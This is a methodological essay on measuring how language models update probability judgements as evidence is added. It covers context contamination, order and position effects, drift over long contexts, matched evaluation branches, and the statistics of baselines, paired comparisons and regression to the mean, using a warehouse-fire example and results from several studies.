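When an evaluator asks for a baseline in the same conversation, that answer stays in the model's context and may affect the next one, whether or not relying on it is rational. Suppose a model that reads the warehouse file and the electrician's report in a fresh context gives a 75% probability of an electrical fault. In a running conversation, it first answers 50% from the file alone and then reads the report. If the earlier 50% gets 30% of the weight in the next answer, roughly the weight in the intensive-care experiment, and the fresh-context 75% gets the rest, the next answer will be 67.5%. The evaluator will record an update of 17.5 points instead of 25.

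Showing a model its earlier answer can distort the measured effect of advice in either direction. In the experiments on city latitudes, we can measure the effect of opposing advice as how often the model changed its answer after seeing the advice, minus how often it did so when the advice was hidden. For Gemma 3 12B, the effect was about 73 percentage points with its first choice hidden and 39 with it visible. For GPT-4o, it was 53 points with the choice hidden and 83 with it visible. Since the effect fell for one model and rose for the other, no single correction factor could fix both results. GPT-4o switched after opposing advice in more than 80% of cases either way, but seeing its own answer almost eliminated the changes it otherwise made when the advice was hidden.

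Including the same baseline answer in every branch keeps the branches matched, but like any shared history, it can affect the response to one report more than another. The simplest solution is to ask for the baseline in a separate copy of the case file and discard that copy. The other copies must contain neither the question nor the answer. Even with the answer replaced by "xx", a question about electrical faults may draw the model's attention to that cause.

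A model's earlier answer can also affect its answer to a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models with pairs of different questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong wrote either Yes or No as the model's answer to the first question and measured how the probabilities for the second question changed. The two versions of each conversation were identical except for that one token. The first answer shifted the second towards Yes for some pairs and towards No for others.

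Armstrong traced most of this effect to a single direction in each model's internal activations. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random one left most of it. Some of the dependence may be legitimate, because the main prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey, and a person's first answer is evidence about their other opinions. Whether or not it is legitimate, the dependence can make branches differ before either report arrives. This happens if, for example, the model is first asked "Was the warehouse well maintained?" and says yes in one branch and no in another.

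Asking a model to elaborate on its answer may change its confidence, even though the request adds no evidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested this on three models over several turns. Average confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed in Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. These results are weak evidence about any of the three models, because the study used only 15 questions per model and its measure of calibration also changed sharply when Gemini answered the same question repeatedly in fresh contexts, where no earlier answer could influence the next.

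The wording of the baseline question matters even in a separate copy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then later decided whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, confidence ratings on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The ratings put a pair of cases in the correct order 5 to 26 percentage points more often for the decision than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. The pattern for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models. If an evaluator asks "What caused the fire?" and then "How confident are you?", the second answer may partly measure how willing the model is to stand by the first. Asking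 directly for the probability of an electrical fault avoids making the model commit to an answer before it gives the number.

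## How the order and amount of earlier text change an update

Hiding a model's earlier answers removes only one source of contamination. In a cumulative context, the model still reads report A before report B, along with anything else in the file. Report A can legitimately change how strongly report B should count as evidence. But the order of the reports and the amount of other text should not affect a perfect reasoner if they carry no information. Several experiments have tested whether they affect language models.

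### Updates at every evidence count

Igoe and colleagues asked language models how likely biological hypotheses were to be true, given between 0 and 16 experimental results. They used three kinds of published data: how drugs affect gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each hypothesis predicts the result of a real experiment that the model doesn't see, such as whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cell. Half of the hypotheses are true. To study updates, the researchers took 256 hypotheses from each kind of data and asked for a probability at all 17 evidence counts, which gave 13,056 answers per model.

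They measured each update in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced for adding up evidence. An update's size in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Multiplying the odds by 10 adds 10 decibans, and multiplying them by 3, as the electrician's report should, adds 4.8. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, which raises a belief from 50% to 55.7%.

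The hidden results show whether the updates were the right size. If they were, hypotheses in which a model raised its belief by 5 decibans should have odds of being true 5 decibans higher than hypotheses that started at a similar level and barely changed. Igoe and colleagues summarise this comparison as a slope, where 1 is correct and anything lower means the model overreacts. All the models had slopes below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning. A model with that slope that goes from 50% to 75% should have stopped at about 54%. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3-30B that the researchers had trained on the task, and only this version had an interval that included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had slopes between these two.

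Imran and colleagues found a slope of 0.46 for Llama 3, which meant the opposite, that the model updated too little. This is because they measured how the model's updates grew with the correct ones, whereas Igoe and colleagues measured how the outcomes varied with the model's updates.

Overreaction in this sense can come from noise. If a model's answers vary by a few points from run to run, its measured updates get larger, but the extra movement predicts nothing, so the slope falls. A low slope is a good reason not to trust the full size of a model's updates, but it doesn't prove that the model gives each result too much weight.

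### Moving one result through a list

A slope calculated from all the updates together can't show whether a result counts for more at the start of a list than at the end. Igoe and colleagues tested this separately. For each hypothesis, they chose one highly relevant result that clearly supported it and placed it at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The same nine neutral results filled the other positions in the same order. The four lists contain the same evidence, so a model that ignores order will give the same probability for each.

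They compared the model's belief when the strong result came first with its average belief when that result came in each of the three later positions. Besides the two leading models and Qwen3-30B, they tested three versions of Qwen3-30B trained on the task, which they call Ibis0. The first states a probability immediately, the second reasons before stating one, and the third, called the classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing text. The last column of the table shows each effect in percentages, for a belief that would be 50% if the strong result came later.

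| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval | Belief if 50% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
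| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Four of the models gave the strong result more weight when it came first, two gave it less, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no reliable difference. The largest order effect was about a fifth the size of the electrician's report's effect, and the order effects in the two leading models were very small. But these are averages, so order could still matter for individual hypotheses if it raises some beliefs and lowers others.

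Reasoning before answering reduced the advantage of coming first by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3-30B and 0.45 in Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3-30B only just excludes zero, so the evidence comes mostly from Ibis0. An accurate model can still be sensitive to order, since the Ibis0 classifier made the best forecasts of all the models and had the largest position effect.

In Ibis0 without reasoning, the strong result had as much influence in last place as in first, so an evaluator who tested only those two positions would have found no effect. This pattern can distort updates in a sequence, because each new report takes last place from the previous one. Suppose a model starts at 50% and adds 1 deciban to the weight of whichever report comes last. The electrician's report then raises the belief by 5.8 decibans instead of 4.8. A firefighter then reports a petrol smell, which is equally strong evidence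 in the other direction. The petrol report gains the extra deciban and the electrician's report loses it, so the belief falls from 5.8 decibans to −1, a drop of 6.8 decibans instead of 4.8. If the second report had also supported an electrical fault, the gain and the loss would have cancelled, and the second update would have been correct.

### The same observations in a different order

The position test moves one strong item among weak ones. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) reordered a whole set of informative observations. They showed models a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and asked for its height at other places. After each point, they recorded the accuracy of the predictions and the model's confidence, measured from the token probabilities of its numerical answers. One order began with the most informative points, another began with the least informative,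 and a third was random. By the end, the model had seen the same points in all three orders.

As a control, the researchers ran the same sequences through a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to the points and calculates how uncertain the fit is at each place. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever the order of the points, but the language models could end with different results. The final answer therefore doesn't have to depend on the order of the points.

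The models' confidence fell at first and then recovered. It reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative points came first than when they came last. An evaluator who saw only one order might wrongly attribute the fall to whichever point the model had just read.

Lei and Cooper attribute the fall to the models revising their beliefs, since each new point can only shrink the set of curves that fit. I think the fall could be reasonable. Someone who expects a straight line should become less certain when a point lies well off it. A Gaussian process with fixed settings can't react this way, because its uncertainty depends on the points' horizontal positions, not their heights. It is therefore a good standard for the final state but a poor one for the steps leading to it.

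They also inserted a false point that contradicted the others, either midway or late in the sequence. Accuracy dropped abruptly in both cases, and the models recovered least when the false point came late and few good points remained to correct it. A low final belief may therefore reflect where the evaluator stopped the sequence rather than what the model would have believed after more good points.

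### After a long debate or a long book

Models often answer questions with far more than ten results in their context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question with no earlier text, filled the context with a related task, and then asked the question again.

In two of the tasks, another model argued with the model under test, either by debating it from the opposite side or by trying to persuade it over ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests with possible safety problems, chosen because one model would accept them and another would refuse. In the other two tasks, no one tried to persuade the model. It either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the same subject on the web. The questions came from a political survey and covered matters such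 as gun control and banning single-use plastics. The table shows how often each model's answer changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
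| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since answers vary from run to run. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's political answers changed after web research, which puts a rough limit on this variation, so it probably explains little of the 13.5% that changed after reading. The debates have no comparable limit, and a model may be close to undecided on requests that other models judge differently. But Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and after the debates GPT-5 had moved an average of 29 points away from the side it started on, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

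A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a debate or a political book may contain good arguments. The debates also keep the model's own arguments in its context, which mixes the effect of earlier text with the effect of the model's earlier answers. Reading is a cleaner test, and it generally moved the models towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because most of the models' initial answers were progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

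When the models read conservative books, the share of changed answers generally rose as the reading grew from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive books, a change usually came early or not at all. In the persuasion task, the models' stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds, but the actions they chose, such as whether to move a ventilator from one patient to another, kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

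### How drift can look like a response to the last item

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how likely an electrical fault is, gets 50%, and then has it read 200 pages of the warehouse's maintenance records. The records contain nothing about the fire, but after reading them the model would answer 60% if asked. The evaluator then adds the guard's report and gets 70%. If the evaluator compares only the first and last answers, they will attribute all 20 points to the report, although 10 of them came before the model read it.

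The mistake is easy to make because the evaluator is thinking only about the guard's report. It can also hide a real effect. If the records had lowered the belief to 40% and the report had raised it back to 50%, the evaluator would conclude that the model had ignored the guard.

The evaluator can remove the drift from the calculation by measuring the belief again just before the guard's report. This measurement has to be made in a separate copy, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answer when it reads the report. The result may still differ from the one from a separate branch, because the model may respond differently to the report after 200 pages than after the case file alone.

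A delayed response is harder to detect. If an argument from the second round of a conversation affects a model's actions only in the eighth, an evaluator who records every round will attribute the change to the eighth round's argument. The late changes in the persuasion task might be delayed responses, but they could equally be responses to the new arguments introduced in each round.

### Position, length or interpretation

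The guard's report might have a different effect late in a file for three reasons. The model may give more or less weight to text in certain positions. It may respond differently to everything once the context is long. Or the earlier text may change how the model uses the report. After many complaints about old wiring, a model may treat flickering lights as stronger evidence. This may be correct, because the likelihood ratio of B can depend on A.

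The four lists in Igoe and colleagues' position test have the same length and contents, so the test isolates the effect of position if the filler is neutral. If the strong result changes how a model interprets the filler after it, some of the measured effect comes from that change in interpretation.

Reordering the points on a curve doesn't change the final length of the text, so length can't explain why the models ended with different results. Reordering does change each point's position and what the model has read before it, so position and interpretation are both still possible explanations. The timing of the models' lowest confidence depended on how informative the early points were, which suggests that interpretation played a role but doesn't prove it.

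Another experiment by Igoe and colleagues is better suited to detecting changes in interpretation. They took a result that supported a hypothesis and made a copy that opposed it equally strongly. Models judged each result alone and then both together. The researchers presented the pair in both orders and averaged the answers to cancel order effects. If a model interprets each result the same way whether or not the other is present, its update on the pair should equal the sum of its separate updates.

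The two differed by 7.5 decibans for Qwen3-30B without reasoning, which is more than the electrician's report is worth. Reasoning reduced the gap to 2.9 decibans. The gap was 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the pair is only one result longer than each single item.

A gap between the combined update and the sum of the separate updates doesn't always mean faulty reasoning. If two records of the same experiment report opposite results, a sensible reader might distrust both and keep their starting belief. This distrust can explain a gap only in a model that responds more strongly to one result than to the other, because equal and opposite separate updates would also sum to zero.

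The reading experiment is the hardest to interpret, because a longer extract from a book contains more political content as well as more words. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effects of content and length by replacing the sentences most closely related to each survey question with a note that they had been redacted. They used three conservative and three progressive texts and ten survey topics. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the conservative texts, both with and without 200 sentences redacted. After the progressive texts, it changed its answer in 70% of cases without redactions and 53% with 200 sentences redacted. With the same number redacted, DeepSeek V3.1 changed its answers less often than before after the conservative texts, but more often after the progressive ones.

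Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broad framing of a text, not from specific information about the topic. The opposite test, in which the model read only the 200 most closely related sentences, makes me doubt this, at least for Grok 4. It changed its answers in 90% and 73% of cases, about as often as with the original reading. A short selection of relevant text was enough, which is also evidence against length as the main cause. Each percentage is based on about 30 cases, so one changed answer moves it by about 3.3 points.

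| Comparison | What differs | Possible causes of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| One strong result at four positions among neutral ones | The position of the strong result | Position |
| The same points in different orders | The position of each point and what comes before it | Position or interpretation |
| Opposing results alone and together, averaged over both orders | Whether the other result is present | Mainly interpretation |
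| Longer and shorter extracts from a book | The amount of text and its content | Length, interpretation or new arguments |

A direct test of length would put the same report immediately before the question and vary the amount of neutral text before the report. Two smaller checks suggest that irrelevant text has little effect on answers. Li and colleagues used a description of a town library as a placebo, and it didn't change their models' answers. Lei and Cooper added a warning about the colour, texture and smell of food, and the predictions stayed close to those from the plain prompt when the model answered each question separately. A relevant warning, that many curves could fit the points, changed the predictions substantially. Both checks used short texts, so neither shows what 80,000 words would do.

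### How much depends on the model

An order effect measured in one model does not reliably predict the effect in another. The version of Ibis0 that answers at once is biased toward the first position, while the version that reasons is biased against it, although both started from the same model. A model's sensitivity to one kind of text may also not predict its sensitivity to another kind well. GPT-5 changed its answers more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet after a debate, but less often than Claude 4 Sonnet after reading.

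These effects can also fade as developers release new models. For *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), a web page that gives results for each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to estimate how much of each effect was left. They classified 22 findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. *Nature* reported the results, and UA.News relayed that report in November 2026 in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

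Two of the expired findings concern context. They were that models have trouble finding facts in the middle of a long text and that they abandon correct answers when challenged. Models' difficulty with instructions spread over several turns had only weakened. This fits a separate retest by Philippe Laban's team, described in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Giving a model a task in pieces over several messages, instead of all at once, reduced performance by 39% in older models and by 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. That experiment measured task performance, so it doesn't show how much the models' beliefs would change.

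Finding a fact in a long text is easier than giving it the right weight. Newer models can generally find facts in the middle of a text, but Claude Opus 5 still gave the same result slightly different weight depending on its position. Queen and Zou judge whether a finding has expired by the overall trend across models, and they note that an expired finding can remain strong in individual models. To rule out an order effect, an evaluator therefore has to test for it using the model and kind of evidence under study.

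## How to build and analyse a set of matched branches

Separate branches keep one report from affecting the answer to another, but an evaluator still has to make the branches match and to tell a real update from chance variation. For the warehouse fire, a small experiment with 100 calls to the model could go like this:

1. Put the case file, the question and the required answer format into one text, save it, and make no further edits.
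2. Ask the question 25 times from this text alone, each time in a fresh context. The average answer is the baseline.
3. Write three short documents to go in the same place in the file. One supports an electrical cause, one opposes it, and one has no bearing on it. All three have the same length, heading and form.
4. Add each document to its own copy of the text and ask the question 25 times per document, again in fresh contexts. Mix all 100 calls in random order.
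5. Compare the averages within this case, then repeat the experiment with other cases, because one fire can't show how the model treats evidence in general.

### Keeping the shared text the same

The first step often goes wrong when conditions need different instructions. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent that searches the scientific literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up. The paper compares three conditions that use the same language model. The model answers from memory, from the abstracts found in a single search, or as the full agent. This comparison has the same structure as a set of branches, because one model answers the same questions from different evidence, although it isn't a study of belief updating.

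Their rule was that conditions could differ only in the evidence that reached the model and what the prompt said about that evidence. They broke it twice during development. The first time, they required the full agent to report the temperature at which a magnetic order applies, but didn't require this in the other two conditions. The scoring program skipped the temperature check when an answer gave no temperature, so omitting it could only help the score. The second time, they gave the full agent the definition of a correct match and the guidelines for assigning confidence but left both out of the simpler prompts, so the comparison partly measured which condition had received the scoring rules. Each mistake changed a conclusion without producing an error message.

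Sun and Peng now build every prompt from one file. An automated test checks that the shared parts are identical character for character, that every condition includes the match definition and the confidence guidelines, and that no prompt mentions tools the model doesn't have. An evaluator can run a similar test on the warehouse branches by deleting the added document from each one and checking that the remaining texts are identical, including blank lines.

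### Supporting, opposing and neutral documents

The supporting document could read, "The electrician opened the junction box by the loading door and found melted wiring." Changing "melted" to "intact" turns it into the opposing document without changing its length or form. But the two findings aren't equally strong. With the earlier figures, melted wiring has a likelihood ratio of 3 and intact wiring has a ratio of one half, so a perfect reasoner that starts at 50% will go up 25 points after the supporting document and down 16.7 points after the opposing one. A model that moves further after the supporting document is therefore not necessarily biased.

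The neutral document is harder to write. If the electrician opens the box and notes only its colour, a reader may reasonably infer that the wiring was fine. It is safer to describe an event where a reader wouldn't expect the wiring to be mentioned, such as "The caretaker opened the storage cupboard by the loading door and found spare overalls."

Someone other than the writer should check which way each document points. If one document in ten points the opposite way from its label, a model that reads every document correctly will seem to make mistakes. Jhang's strengthening and weakening sentences came from an existing collection. When people other than the writers checked that collection, they judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening ones. Jhang rated 20 more sentences without seeing their labels, and 17 of the ratings matched.

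An evaluator can avoid writing new text by swapping two pieces of existing text. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues swapped the records of two observers who disagree about a fact, such as which cabinet holds a binder. One observer's past reports were right in 7 of 8 cases and the other's in 4 of 8. The model answers in a fresh context each time, and the effect of the swap is the change in how often it chooses the cabinet named by the observer whose record improved.

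Across the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, this effect ranged from 0 percentage points in Qwen3.8-27B to 100 in GPT-6 Sol. It was 6.3 in GPT-5.4, 33.0 in Claude Opus 4.7, 73.0 in Grok 4.3 and 88.3 in Kimi-K2.6. Six other models, all fairly small, had effects between 0.3 and 8.6 points. The thirteenth model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave too few valid answers to estimate the effect.

*CellChain* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar swap in questions about which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug. The prompt described each line's history of responses to other drugs. Attaching each history to the wrong line lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across 18 models. The words in the prompt were nearly the same either way, so the models must have used the link between each history and its cell line. The swap does not show how the models would answer without any histories.

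Keeping the length equal can also hide the value of added evidence. In another *CellChain* task, one condition adds notes on biological processes, one adds background on the wider system, and one adds both, all within the same limit on the amount of evidence. The combined condition therefore has less room for each kind, so the second kind may still be useful even if the combined condition scores no better than the others.

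### What the neutral branch removes

Besides adding evidence, a new document makes the file longer, moves the original text further from the question, and may suggest that the evaluator expects a different answer. The neutral branch measures the combined effect of these changes.

Suppose the average answers are 50% at baseline, 54% with the neutral document, 75% with the supporting one and 30% with the opposing one. Adding any document seems to raise the answer by about 4 points. Compared with the neutral branch, which accounts for this, the supporting document raises the answer by 21 points and the opposing one lowers it by 24. Compared with the baseline, the changes are 25 and 20 points, which makes the supporting document look stronger.

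Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text had a much larger effect in a follow-up experiment with three Qwen models. Just before the final question, they inserted either a ledger that restated the facts about each source or irrelevant text of almost the same length. They measured how much the model's choice depended on the order of the reports and on the observers' records. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B in percentage points.

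| Text added before the question | Effect of report order | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant text | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Ledger of the facts | 2.1 | 25.2 |

Irrelevant text reduced the model's sensitivity to order by about two thirds as much as the ledger did. Only the ledger made the model use the records more, so that effect came from the restated facts. The effect of irrelevant text also varied across models. In Qwen3.5-9B, it roughly doubled the order effect, from 16.7 to 34.9 points. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of irrelevant text once and apply the result to every model.

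Li and colleagues found that a description of a town library didn't change their models' answers about a coin. This doesn't show that a neutral branch is unnecessary, because irrelevant text can leave the average answer unchanged while changing how strongly the model responds to something else in the prompt. Subtracting the neutral branch doesn't correct for that change, because it removes only the part of the effect that is the same whatever the added document says.

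Comparison with the neutral branch also can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of its topic. A document about melted wiring may make an electrical cause seem more likely just by mentioning wiring. A second neutral document could raise the topic without giving any findings, for example "The electrician will open the junction box by the loading door and inspect the wiring on Friday." Zeng and Zhang likewise used two controls, one that repeated old measurements and one that said there were no new ones.

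### Why the baseline has to be repeated

If a model answers 50% from the case file and 60% after the report, the report may have had no effect. Suppose repeated answers to the same text have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two single answers to that text will then differ by more than 10 points almost half the time. Researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly to estimate the standard deviation.

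Standard deviations of this size occur in practice. If a model's answers are normally distributed, the average gap between two of them is 1.13 standard deviations. The gaps that Jhang found between repeated answers therefore correspond to standard deviations of about 8.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 6.8 for OLMo-2-7B and 2 for gpt-6.1-sol. To measure an average with the same precision, an evaluator needs about 18 times as many answers from Qwen3-8B as from gpt-6.1-sol.

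Turning off random sampling reduces the noise but may not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues ran their Qwen models this way and later resent 7,520 of the same requests. The answer changed in 1.4% of cases for the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.4% for each of the two larger ones. They measured the effects of the added text against the baseline from the second run, so a change in the system between the two runs could not be mistaken for an effect of the text.

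Saved replies can also make noise look too small. Sun and Peng had a second model judge difficult comparisons by a majority of three votes, then discovered that the service they used had been returning saved replies, so the three votes were one answer repeated. They ran the checks again with new calls, and every verdict stayed the same. If 25 answers from a model with random sampling turned on are identical word for word, the evaluator should suspect saved replies before concluding that the model is perfectly consistent.

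### Two updates from one baseline

With a standard deviation of 10 points and 25 answers per condition, each average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{25}=2$ points. An update is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_0)=\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 2.8.$$

Here $\bar Y_A$ is the average answer with report A, and $\bar Y_0$ is the average answer with the case file alone. A measured update of 25 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 19.5 to 30.5 points, and one of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

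The update for report B uses the same baseline, so the two updates share its error. If the baseline average happens to come out at 47% when the model's long-run average is 50%, both updates look 3 points too big. Their covariance is the variance of the baseline average, which is 4, and each update has a variance of 8. The correlation between them is therefore

$$\frac{4}{8}=0.5.$$

Comparing every branch with the same baseline makes a set of updates less convincing than it appears. If an evaluator tests five irrelevant documents, the model's answer may rise after every one by chance. This would happen about 3% of the time if the five comparisons were independent, but about 17% of the time with a shared baseline of the same size as each branch, because one low baseline average can produce all five rises.

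The shared error disappears when the evaluator compares the branches directly:

$$(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_0)-(\bar Y_B-\bar Y_0)=\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B.$$

This difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, the same as a single update. An analyst who forgets that the updates are correlated will calculate $\sqrt{8+8}=4$ points instead. A 7-point difference between the reports is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly strong evidence that they differ, but this analyst will calculate 1.75 and may dismiss it.

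Jhang's main measure uses this cancellation. It averages the rise after the strengthening sentence and the fall after the weakening one, both measured from the same starting answer $p_0$:

$$\frac{(p_S-p_0)+(p_0-p_W)}{2}=\frac{p_S-p_W}{2}.$$

The starting answer cancels out of this measure. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, noise gives the measure a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 14.1 for a single update. Across Jhang's 15 set-ups, 45 to 77% of the updates in the wrong direction were no larger than 10 points. In 54 to 84% of the wrong-direction updates, the model still gave at least as high a probability after the strengthening sentence as after the weakening one. Noise in the starting answer probably explains some of these apparent mistakes.

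The baseline is useful even though it cancels from these comparisons. Without it, an evaluator who found a 40-point gap between the supporting and opposing branches could not tell whether the model had responded to both documents or only one. When several branches share a baseline, it makes sense to sample the baseline more often than any single branch. For measuring each of $k$ branches against the baseline, the best ratio of baseline answers to answers per branch is $\sqrt{k}$ to 1. With four branches and 150 calls, 50 baseline answers and 25 per branch give each update a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equal split, and reduce the correlation between updates from 0.5 to 0.33.

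### From one case to many

In an experiment with many cases, the answers to each case vary from run to run, and the true effect of the evidence varies from case to case. In Jhang's tests, the choice of sentences affected the results more than run-to-run variation did. Asking again changed the result for a pair of sentences by an average of 5.7 points in Qwen3-8B, 7.2 in OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 in gpt-6.1-sol, while the standard deviation between pairs was 16.9, 23.7 and 15.3 points respectively.

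Suppose the true updates have a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, and an evaluator collects 25 answers per condition for each of 100 cases. That makes 5,000 calls for a baseline and one branch. The average update has a standard error of about 1.5 points, nearly all of it from differences between cases. An analyst who treats all 5,000 answers as independent and counts only the 10-point noise between repeated answers will calculate a standard error of 0.28 points, less than a fifth of the correct value. Asking once per condition in 2,500 cases would take the same number of calls and reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. Adding cases is therefore a better use of calls than repeating answers, unless the evaluator cares about one particular case rather than the average.

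The bootstrap takes both sources into account without any formula. A program draws cases at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. Each case keeps its answers from every condition. The program recalculates the effect, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Zhang and colleagues redrew whole scenarios 5,000 times, and Jhang did the same with the images that the sentences describe.

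Resampling the same materials for every condition can reveal a difference that separate intervals would obscure. Sun and Peng resampled their 18 materials 10,000 times, using the same draw for all three conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.548 from memory (interval 0.429 to 0.655) and 0.676 with a single search (0.607 to 0.740). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.016 to 0.255, excludes zero, so the search probably helped. Materials that were hard in one condition tended to be hard in the other, and the paired comparison removes that shared variation in difficulty.

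An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a report corrects 20 answers out of 100 and makes 18 others wrong, accuracy rises by only 2 points although 38 answers have changed. Xia and colleagues count corrections and new errors separately for this reason, and found that many answers had changed even where accuracy differed little. Jhang describes two college football players in a game and adds that all the players are 10 years old. A small Gemma model went from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this addition as a fact, but from 80% to 100% when the prompt presented it as something "someone said". The model apparently treated the hearsay as absurd, and an average discount for hearsay would not show this.

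Missing answers can undo the matching. If a model refuses to answer mainly in the opposing branch, the cases left there no longer match those in the supporting branch. Xia and colleagues drop a case from every condition if it fails a quality check in any of them. This keeps the comparison fair for the remaining cases, though those cases may be unusual. In Zhang and colleagues' record swap, Qwen3.5-4B gave usable pairs of answers in only 139 of 300 scenarios. The estimated effect was 8.6 points, but it could lie anywhere from −41.7 to 49.3, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

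### Choosing cases by their baseline

An evaluator who wants to know whether strong beliefs are harder to change may select cases where the model starts at 90%. Using the same answers to select the cases and to measure the baseline creates a false update.

Suppose the model's long-run average answers for a large set of cases centre on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and single answers scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator asks once about each case and keeps the cases where the model said 90%. Some of these have a long-run average of 90%, but others have a lower average and happened to draw a high answer. Cases that average 80% are more common than cases that average close to 100%, so the lucky draws outnumber the unlucky ones. If both kinds of variation are bell-shaped, the expected long-run average of the selected cases is

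$$50+\frac{20^2}{20^2+10^2}\times(90-50)=82.$$

If the evaluator asks again with no new evidence, the answers will average 82%, and the belief will seem to have fallen by 8 points. This is regression to the mean. A supporting report that raised the belief by 8 points would appear to do nothing, and an opposing report would look 8 points stronger than it is.

The same thing happens when an analyst keeps all the cases and plots each update against its baseline. A baseline that is too high by chance makes the update too low. With one baseline answer per case, this alone produces a slope of −0.2, which makes it look as if the model gives less extreme answers when asked again. Averaging 25 baseline answers per case shrinks the slope to −0.01.

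Selecting cases with moderate baselines can also create a false update. If the model's long-run averages centre on 80%, cases selected for an answer of 50% will average 56% when the model answers again, even without new evidence. Selecting the cases with one batch of answers and measuring the baseline with another prevents this. A neutral branch would reveal the false update, and comparing the supporting and opposing branches directly avoids it, because neither branch uses the answers that selected the case.

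### Room to move near 0% and 100%

A belief of 90% can rise by only 10 percentage points but can fall by 90. Two common ways to correct for this are to measure updates in log-odds and to divide each update by the largest possible change in that direction, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts as one half. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same data. The table shows how a perfect reasoner updates on a report with a likelihood ratio of 3.

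| Starting belief | Belief after the report | Change in points | Share of available room | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 17% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 64% | 1.10 |

Only the log-odds are constant. For a starting belief $p$ and a likelihood ratio $L$ above 1, a perfect reasoner uses up the share

$$\frac{(L-1)\,p}{1+(L-1)\,p}$$

of the available room, which grows with $p$. An analyst who divides by the room will therefore conclude that this reasoner responds more strongly to supporting evidence the more it already believes the claim. Division also creates a false asymmetry between good and bad evidence. From 90%, a supporting report with a ratio of 3 uses 64% of the room above, while an equally strong opposing report lowers the belief to 75% and uses only 17% of the room below.

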